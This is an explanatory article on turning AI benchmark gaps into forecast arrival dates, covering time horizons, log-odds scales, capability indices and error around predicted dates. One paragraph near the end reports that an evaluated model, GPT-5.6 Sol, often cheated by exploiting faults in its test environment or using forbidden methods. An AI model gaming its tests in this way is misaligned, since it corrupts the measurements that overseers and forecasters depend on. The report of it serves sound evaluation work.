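# Converting benchmark gaps into arrival dates for AI capabilities

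## How a benchmark gap becomes a date

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often give a date, such as the year when a system will do the work of a software engineer or run a research project without help. Many of these dates are based on test results. A forecaster takes the score that would mark the ability in question, subtracts the score of the best current system, and estimates how long systems will take to close the gap if they keep improving at their recent pace. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public data behind such forecasts, describes the method as picking an indicator, estimating how fast it changes, and finding the day on which it crosses a threshold. Dates are appealing because a score alone doesn't show how much time is left to prepare.

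### Benchmarks, baselines and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a rule for marking the answers. A system's score is usually the percentage of answers it gets right. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a well-known benchmark, is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, puts the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 on this exam at about 44 per cent in 2020. By 2024 several leading models scored over 86 per cent. The exam's human baseline, the result that people achieve on the same tasks, is the human expert score of about 90 per cent.

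Good human baselines take a lot of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, paid skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and offered bonuses for success and speed. For its main task set, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, and estimated the length when nobody had succeeded. A baseline depends on who the people were, what tools they had and how long they worked. Costa asks forecasters to state all of this and not to treat one old human score as a fixed measure of human ability.

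The threshold is the score or level at which a forecaster will say the capability has arrived, and it is often a human baseline. For example, on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, METR counts an AI system's run as a success if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The benchmark gap is the difference between a system's score and the threshold. The arrival date is the first date any system reaches the threshold.

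Every benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, so all systems score near zero if the questions are far too hard and near the top if they are too easy. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attributes rapid saturation to this limited range, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Forecasting an ability well beyond today's systems therefore requires a measure with a higher ceiling. A common choice is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent.

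### The arithmetic

Where a score rises by about the same number of points each year, the conversion is a division:

time to arrival = (threshold − current score) ÷ points gained per year

On MMLU, for example, the best scores rose by about 42 points from 2020 to 2024, or 10.5 points a year. The leading models were then four points below the human experts, a gap that would take a little under five months to close at that rate.

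Time horizons and many other measures grow by multiplication. If a quantity now stands at H and doubles every D months, then after t months it stands at H × 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to the target and solving for t gives:

time to arrival = log₂(target ÷ current level) × doubling time

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the current value and the target. The formula still divides a gap by a rate, but the gap is now measured in doublings.

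Suppose the best system has a time horizon of 10 hours and the threshold is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Going from 10 to 160 hours takes four doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach the threshold in 16 months. If it doubles every seven months, it will take 28 months. Counting from December 2026, the arrival date would be April 2028 in the first case and April 2029 in the second.

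Both doubling times come from real forecasts. METR (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adopted four months as his median estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). METR has since published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from those measurements.

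An error in the measured gap shifts the arrival date by a fixed amount, but an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling. If every measured horizon is ten times too long, the true gap is about 3.3 doublings larger, so at seven months per doubling the capability arrives about 23 months later than calculated. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, argues in the method's favour that a tenfold measurement error moves the date by only about two years. By contrast, overestimating the doubling time by three months makes the calculated date one year too late over four doublings and two years too late over eight.

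*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses only three inputs to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. The inputs are based on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the threshold for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means that the AI gives no help. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

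### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formula is only as reliable as its four unstated assumptions: that equal steps on the scale are equally hard, that the past rate of progress will continue, that reaching the threshold means having the real capability, and that progress should be measured against calendar time.

Dividing a gap by a rate treats every step as the same size. The last four points on an exam may be much harder to gain than the four before them, if the easy questions went first, and a system may not get from 80 hours to 160 as easily as it got from 10 to 20. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares measures of AI capability with temperature, which is an interval scale because one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, so a higher score may show that one system is better than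 another without showing by how much.

The uplift example makes the stakes visible. Staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic, which Lifland and his co-authors cite, had uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value and carried forward from 2 to 20, those two figures give an arrival in a little over eight months if uplift minus one grows exponentially, and in almost fourteen if uplift itself does. The data are identical in both calculations. (The three forecasters did not take the surveys at face value, and used a slower rate.)

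The most familiar of the four assumptions is that progress continues at a steady rate. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its combined capability score to October 2028, but also warns that the method leaves out whatever drives the trend. Progress might slow down, or AI systems might speed it up by contributing to AI research. A forecaster who assumes continuity still has to choose which past period to extrapolate from. When METR fitted its trend to 2024 and 2025 alone, its estimated arrival date for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier.

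A threshold on a test also has to correspond to a capability outside the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be scored by a program. The human completion times are also more like those of a new hire than those of someone who knows the project. Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

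The date depends on the time horizon the forecaster requires. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one year, at 80 per cent reliability, because a new model had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by a little over six months at his four-month doubling time. The date also depends on what counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in widespread products and from measurable effects on the economy or on security. An arrival date based on a benchmark refers to when the capability first exists.

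Finally, the formula measures progress in months, but AI systems improve through computing power, better algorithms and researchers' work, and a year may contain more or less of each. A capability could grow steadily with computing power and still speed up or slow down over time, depending on how quickly companies buy chips. Costa therefore lists the progression axis, the quantity against which progress is measured, among the things a forecaster must specify. The AI Futures Project's main model uses computing power adjusted for better algorithms. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. At twice the historical rate, progress that would have taken 16 months takes eight.

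### A date, a spread of dates and an opinion

If each input to the formula is a single number, the result is a single date, or point date, with no indication of how wrong it might be. A probability distribution over dates shows this uncertainty by assigning a chance to early, middling and late arrivals. Forecasters usually summarise the distribution by percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which they think the event has a 10 per cent chance of having happened, and the 50th percentile, or median, is the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened.

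In August 2026 the three members of the AI Futures Project published these distributions for the automated coder, on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
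| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The dates are lopsided because a capability cannot arrive before today but can be delayed indefinitely. Lifland's median is two and a half years after his 10th percentile, while his 90th percentile is four decades after his median. The medians differ by a little over two years, but a reader who compared only those would miss the one-in-ten chance Lifland gives to a wait until after 2070.

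Kokotajlo's median in the table is also six months earlier than May 2028, the date the three-input formula gave with his own numbers. His published forecast takes in more than that one calculation. Anyone who extrapolates from the same data with the same rule will get the same date, but an expert's judgement is a stated belief that needs no formula and may draw on trends, private knowledge or a general sense of the field.

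Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Such answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to a question about the full automation of labour was 2116.

Most published forecasts combine a formula with judgement. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how, in January 2026, she predicted what the best time horizon would be at the end of that year. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours, and slightly fewer than two doublings a year would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours. She suspected that the recent trend was faster than the long-run one, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about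 15 and an 80th of about 40. Even the simplest formula requires judgement about its inputs. Lifland and colleagues estimated from the Anthropic surveys that uplift minus one was doubling about every three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to researchers who felt that growth was slower.

### Who makes these conversions, and why

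Evaluation organisations make forecasts from their own measurements. In March 2025 METR extrapolated the trend in its measurements to predict that, in under five years, AI agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI, which tracks computing power and benchmark results, combine data from many sources. AI companies also make forecasts. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Outsiders also extrapolate from companies' internal data. Lifland and colleagues used a graph of how far Anthropic had automated its research tasks to derive a date in late 2027 for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers.

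People use these dates to make different decisions. Several AI companies have safety policies that require stronger precautions once a model reaches a dangerous capability, and a date indicates how long they have to build those precautions. Investors and laboratory heads use expected dates to invest and plan research. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare contingency plans with observable triggers, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own. They also cite 2024 wargames in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how much lead time they believed they had. The AI Futures Project links a date to policy most directly. In November 2026, its forecasters concluded that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and they therefore called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier AI development.

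## Choosing a scale on which the gap can be measured

The size of a benchmark gap depends on the units a forecaster uses. Test results usually come as percentages, but a forecaster can also express them as odds, as the time humans need for the same tasks, or as positions on a combined index. The choice of units determines which improvements count as equal, which changes the forecast arrival date.

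### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose one system improves from 50 to 55 per cent on a test and another improves from 90 to 95. Both gain five points. But the first still makes nine mistakes for every ten it used to make, while the second makes only half as many as before. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, reflect this difference. If p is the share of right answers, then:

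log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On this scale, the step from 50 to 55 per cent is 0.20 and the step from 90 to 95 per cent is 0.75, almost four times as large. A score of 50 per cent maps to zero, and a perfect score maps to infinity.

The choice of scale changes the estimate even for the small MMLU gap in the previous section. The leading models rose from 44 per cent in 2020 to 86 per cent in 2024, and human experts score 90. At the average pace in percentage points, the models would close the gap in a little under five months. In log-odds, they gained 2.06 over the four years, or 0.51 a year. The remaining gap is 0.38, which would take about nine months to close at that rate.

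Costa offers weak evidence in favour of log-odds, from six systems with scores on both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gain of one unit on MMLU goes with a gain on MMLU-Pro of 0.98 units in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in the logarithm of the score. The log-odds figure is close to 1, so on that scale the two exams differ by little more than a constant shift. However, with only six systems, the 95 per cent interval for that figure is 0.79 to 1.16, and MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options, so it may not test quite the same thing.

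### Floors, ceilings and the S-shaped curve

Using log-odds assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100 per cent, but many tests have a narrower range. On MMLU, random guessing earns about 25 per cent. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a system can't score much above 93 per cent without cheating. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent, and Lee notes that differences within such a narrow range could be random noise.

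A forecaster can allow for this by expressing scores as a fraction of the range from floor to ceiling, here 25 to 93.5 per cent, before taking log-odds. The four points between 86 and 90 then cover more than half of the remaining distance to the ceiling, and the estimated wait grows from nine months to thirteen. A threshold of 95 per cent would lie above the ceiling, but the simple division in percentage points would still predict that systems reach it in about ten months.

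Scores between the floor and the ceiling tend to follow an S-shaped curve as systems improve. A typical test has a few easy questions, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones, so scores rise slowly while systems can answer only the easy questions, quickly as they begin to answer the middling ones, and slowly again when only the hardest are left. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reaches the same shape from a simpler assumption, that accuracy rises in proportion to ability except where a test is much too easy or much too hard for the system.

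A straight line fitted to the slow early part of an S-curve gives too late a date, and one fitted to the steep middle gives too early a date for any threshold near the top. The main reason to use log-odds is that they turn a logistic curve, the most common form of S-curve, into a straight line. They don't help much with a new and very hard test, because a forecaster who has seen only the flat beginning cannot tell where the steep part will start.

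### Task length as a measure of difficulty

Once a test is saturated, forecasters have to move to a harder one, and percentage scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. For example, Lee reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions that appeared in early 2025, rose from 13.4 per cent at its release to 44.7 per cent by April 2026. The exam is plainly harder than MMLU, but these figures don't show how much harder.

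METR's time horizon gets round this by describing every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, combined RE-Bench with a broader set of software tasks called HCAST and 66 new short tasks. The version METR adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. An AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

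chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each system. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80 per cent and solving for t gives:

80 per cent time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

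Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of only about 70 minutes. A forecaster who requires 80 per cent reliability therefore starts more than three doublings further from any given task length. The same formula would give a 99 per cent horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR does not report horizons at that level. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

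Among tasks as long as a model's 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length also has to refer to work that cannot easily be split up, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

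Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning, a difference of between five and seven doublings. In video understanding, the time a task takes humans predicted AI success so poorly that the measure may not apply.

### One index from many benchmarks

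Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes another route. It needs no human times. It relies on the fact that many models have taken several of the same tests, so a model that took both an old exam and a new one links the two. The method resembles item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is again a logistic curve:

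score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on the benchmark respond to capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. Each extra unit of capability adds α to the model's log-odds on the benchmark, so the index amounts to a log-odds scale shared by many benchmarks. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

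The scores alone cannot fix the zero point or the size of the unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch's researchers therefore set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, and fixed the slope of that test at one. On this scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The published index uses different units for the same quantity.)

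A gap of one unit has no obvious practical meaning, so the researchers compared the index with METR's time horizon measurements. Capability was closely related to the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison was 0.62. In the fitted equation, each additional unit of capability corresponds to a fortyfold increase in task length, and GPT-5's horizon is about three hours.

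A single score hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The index can also overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them come from the flat bottom of the curve. This may make a threshold set on one of those benchmarks look further off than it is.

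### Whether each doubling is the same amount of progress

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it, so each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how difficult each task was for the AIs, then fitted a flexible curve from human time to AI difficulty, requiring only that the curve never fall.

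The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend wasn't an accident of fitting, the two statisticians repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their predictions were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly systems from the GPT-4 era. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the correction hardly changes the estimates for current models.

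It doesn't overturn the exponential trend either. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart appears to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

The conversion into minutes matters more for forecasts, because the threshold is often a task length that no one has yet tested. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. In the earlier example of a rise from 10 hours to 160, fewer than two of the four doublings fall within that range. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the straight line should continue for longer tasks. Steady gains in ability will bring month-long tasks within reach sooner than the formula predicts if difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, or later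 if it rises more steeply.

### When the test itself changes

A trend that spans a revision of a test mixes two scales. When METR moved from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and replaced or corrected some existing ones. As a result, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

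For the seven systems that Costa could compare, one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (slope 1.206, 95 per cent interval 1.021 to 1.390). A forecaster who takes the gap from the new version and the rate from the old one would therefore overestimate the wait by about a fifth. But seven systems are too few to establish the slope firmly. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size can reliably detect only a slope that differs from one by about 25 per cent or more, and that detecting a 10 per cent difference would require about 31 systems.

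The audit found a similar shortage of data for plotting capability against computing power instead of time. Only seven of its 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers don't release the model weights, 19 have no compute estimate because the companies had disclosed too little. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon.

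METR's programme also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73 per cent. The 52 results share tasks, marking rules and a statistical method, so an error in any of these could affect them all in the same direction. Two forecasts with different authors may therefore rest on largely the same evidence. Costa selected the systems for the audit and does not present them as a complete record of the field. The finding is no criticism of METR, whose openness about its methods made much of the analysis possible.

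### Measurement error at the top of the range

When an ordinary exam saturates, the scores bunch together just below the ceiling. On a time-horizon test, however, METR can only locate the task length at which a system succeeds 50 per cent of the time if the system fails a good number of long tasks. Once it passes most of them, the estimate could be almost anything above a certain length. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has timed people on five of these and estimated how long the other 26 would take them.

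The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over 14 months of progress even at the fast rate of one doubling every four months. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

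Barry recalculated the Opus 4.6 horizon under several other reasonable assumptions:

| Change to the analysis | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times (a rough estimate) | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Better results on short tasks would lower the horizon because they would make the fitted logistic curve steeper. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there force it into a gentler slope. With no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain the other end, the gentler curve crosses the 50 per cent line at a longer task length.

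The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of the times METR guessed are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. This probably inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. Barry tentatively suggests reducing them by about 30 per cent, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

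A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final estimates, which made the intervals 14 per cent wider. A consistent timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. That would shift an arrival date by about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months at four months per doubling, but it would not change the growth rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to take on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

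The largest uncertainty in the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, came from how to score cheating. The model often cheated, either by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task ruled out. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed most of the evidence on several long tasks.

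The first two figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, so at four months per doubling the marking rule alone could move an arrival date by a year and a half. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement is sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use the same result as fresh evidence that the trend has continued.

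Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of timing one person on a single 160-hour task at $8,000 or more, and it may be hard to find anyone who can spare a month. The latest update, from Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the human times for the new long tasks are estimates. The new tasks raise the top of the scale, but how long people take to do them is still uncertain.

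### The case for an imperfect scale in human time

Researchers who use the time horizon generally accept these criticisms. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally and calls the benchmark nearly saturated, but she still considers human time the most useful way to make test results intuitive. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calls the measure probably the best single benchmark, but warns that it covers only coding and that the choice of tasks may have shaped the trend.

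Their argument is strongest over long periods. GPT-2 could manage tasks that took a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could manage tasks that took about three hours, so Lee can describe GPT-5's tasks as 5,400 times longer. Percentage scores don't allow that comparison, because any exam that GPT-2 could partly pass would be trivial for GPT-5. Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, the multiple is a poor measure of how much ability was gained, but the two lengths still describe what each model could do. Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time predicts AI difficulty well across METR's tasks as a whole.

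The best scale depends on the threshold. For a score on an exam that is still some way from its ceiling, log-odds corrected for guessing and faulty questions are enough, without any measure of human time. The ECI is better suited to comparing models in general, because it draws on far more tests than METR's measure and so depends less on any one set of tasks. But anyone forecasting when AI will handle a month-long software project has to translate that threshold into ECI units first. Epoch's translation uses METR's time horizons, so any error in those horizons also affects an ECI-based forecast.

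## Calculating the error around a predicted date

Even a perfectly measured gap would not give an exact date, because progress is faster in some years than in others. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for how large a forecast error this irregularity can cause, and tests it by hindcasting on 53 technologies. The formula needs only the average rate of progress, its variability from year to year and the length of the record.

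### Progress as a random walk

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the logarithm of their cost falls by a roughly constant amount. Forecasters usually fit a regression line to such data:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and e(t) is that year's deviation from the line. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

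y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's log cost is the previous year's plus the drift and a random shock, n(t). The shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. Without randomness, both equations give the same straight line.

The regression and the random walk differ in how a shock affects later forecasts. Suppose a shortage pushes this year's price 20 per cent above the trend. Under the regression, the shock affects only this year, so the best guess for next year is back on the trend line. Under the random walk, next year's change starts from the higher price, so every later forecast is also about 20 per cent higher. The log cost after t years in the random walk is y(0) + μt plus the sum of all the shocks so far.

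A regression forecast also gets less certain with distance, because the slope is only an estimate. If the slope were known exactly, the expected error would be the same 20 years ahead as one year ahead, whereas in a random walk it would still grow.

Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. Most of their cost records were too short for the standard statistical tests to choose between the two models. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) faced the same choice in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, which relates the costs of 51 products to cumulative production instead of time. In about half the cases, the regression showed a warning sign of a spurious relationship, and it generally left more variation unexplained. They also preferred the random walk, though they had too little data for a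 rigorous test.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes in cost and wants to predict the cost τ years ahead. The estimated drift, μ̂, is the average of the m changes. The years in between cancel out, so this is simply the last log cost minus the first, divided by m. The forecast is the latest log cost plus τ times μ̂, and its error is:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

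The shocks n(t+1) to n(t+τ) are those still to come. Each has variance K², so together they contribute τK². The term τ(μ − μ̂) comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add up:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Over short periods, future shocks cause most of the error, and uncertainty about the drift causes the rest. The two contribute equally when the forecast period is as long as the data record. With five years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, uncertainty about the drift contributes four times as much variance as the shocks.

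Only a longer record reduces the uncertainty about the drift. Collecting data monthly instead of yearly gives 12 times as many changes, but each covers a twelfth of the time, so the formula gives the same variance. More frequent data do improve the estimate of K.

Forecasters rarely know K, so they estimate it from the same m changes, which may come from an unusually calm period. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor adds about 15 per cent to the expected squared error if m is 16 and doubles it if m is five. If m is three or less, the expected squared error has no finite value. They also replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability.

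### From an error in cost to an error in date

If log cost falls by 0.5 a year, a forecast that is wrong by 0.5 in log cost is wrong by about a year in time. Dividing the error in level by the drift therefore converts it into an error in date. With μ now standing for the size of the yearly fall and G for the gap in log cost:

predicted wait τ = G ÷ μ

standard error of the date ≈ (K ÷ μ) × √(τ + τ²/m)

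Transistors and DRAM (the main memory chips in computers), two of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, illustrate how volatility affects a predicted date. The cost of transistors had a drift of 0.50 a year and a volatility of 0.24, so in about two years out of three it fell by between 23 and 52 per cent. DRAM had a similar drift, 0.45, but a volatility of 0.38, so the equivalent range was 7 to 56 per cent.

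For a tenfold fall in cost, G is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. Suppose the forecaster has five yearly changes (m = 5) and knows K. For transistors, the predicted wait τ is 2.30 ÷ 0.50, or 4.6 years. Then τ + τ²/m is 4.6 + 4.2, or 8.8, and its square root is 2.97. Multiplying by K, which is 0.24, gives an error of 0.71 in log cost, and dividing that by 0.50 gives an error of 1.4 years.

| Tenfold fall in cost | Transistors | DRAM |
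|---|---|---|
| Predicted wait | 4.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Standard error from future shocks | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Standard error from the estimated drift | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Both together, five yearly changes | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Both together, full record (37 and 36 changes) | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The predicted waits are six months apart, but the DRAM date is almost twice as uncertain as the transistor date. One typical bad year delays the transistor date by about six months and the DRAM date by about ten months. Seven times as much data reduces the DRAM error to 2.0 years, and no amount of past data could reduce it below 1.9.

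These figures are somewhat optimistic. If the forecaster has to estimate K from the same five changes, the standard errors rise to 2.0 years for transistors and 3.8 for DRAM. A good year may also make another good year more likely. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by carrying part of each year's shock into the next. With a carry-over of 63 per cent, the value that best matched the errors in their hindcast, the standard errors are 1.8 and 3.5 years even when K is known.

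### Why the late tail is longer

With K known, the usual 95 per cent range for DRAM is 5.1 years plus or minus 5.3, so it starts 0.2 years before the date of the forecast. A symmetrical range is a fair approximation when the error is small compared with the wait, but here the error is slightly larger than the wait.

The exact answer for a known drift is the first-passage distribution, which gives the probability of each possible time at which a random walk first reaches a set level. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review its many uses. In one of them, the walk represents the distance between the positions of management and workers during a strike, and the strike ends when the distance first reaches zero. If the drift points towards the threshold, the waiting time has an inverse Gaussian distribution. *Inverse Gaussian Distribution, Introduction and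 Applications* (2025) gives its density, which in the notation used here is:

f(t) = G ÷ (K√(2πt³)) × exp(−(G − μt)² ÷ (2K²t))

*Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) gives the mean and variance for a volatility of one. Rescaled to any volatility, they are:

mean = G/μ

variance = GK²/μ³

For DRAM, the mean is 5.1 years and the standard deviation is 1.9, the same as the table's figure for future shocks alone. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side. The 10th percentile is 3.0 years, the median is 4.8 and the 90th percentile is 7.6, so the 90th percentile is one year further from the median than the 10th is.

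The reason is that slow progress leaves more time for further shocks. A lucky run takes the cost to the threshold quickly and ends the wait, but after an unlucky run, more bad years may follow before the cost gets there. The density accounts for this through the t in the denominator 2K²t, which widens the spread of possible costs over time. Ten years out, each further year of waiting for DRAM is only about half as likely as the one before, whereas under a bell curve that ratio would keep falling.

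The first-passage distribution also counts brief crossings. After 4.8 years, the DRAM cost has a 43 per cent chance of being below the threshold and a 50 per cent chance of having been below it at some point. An arrival date is a first crossing, so the 50 per cent figure is the relevant one.

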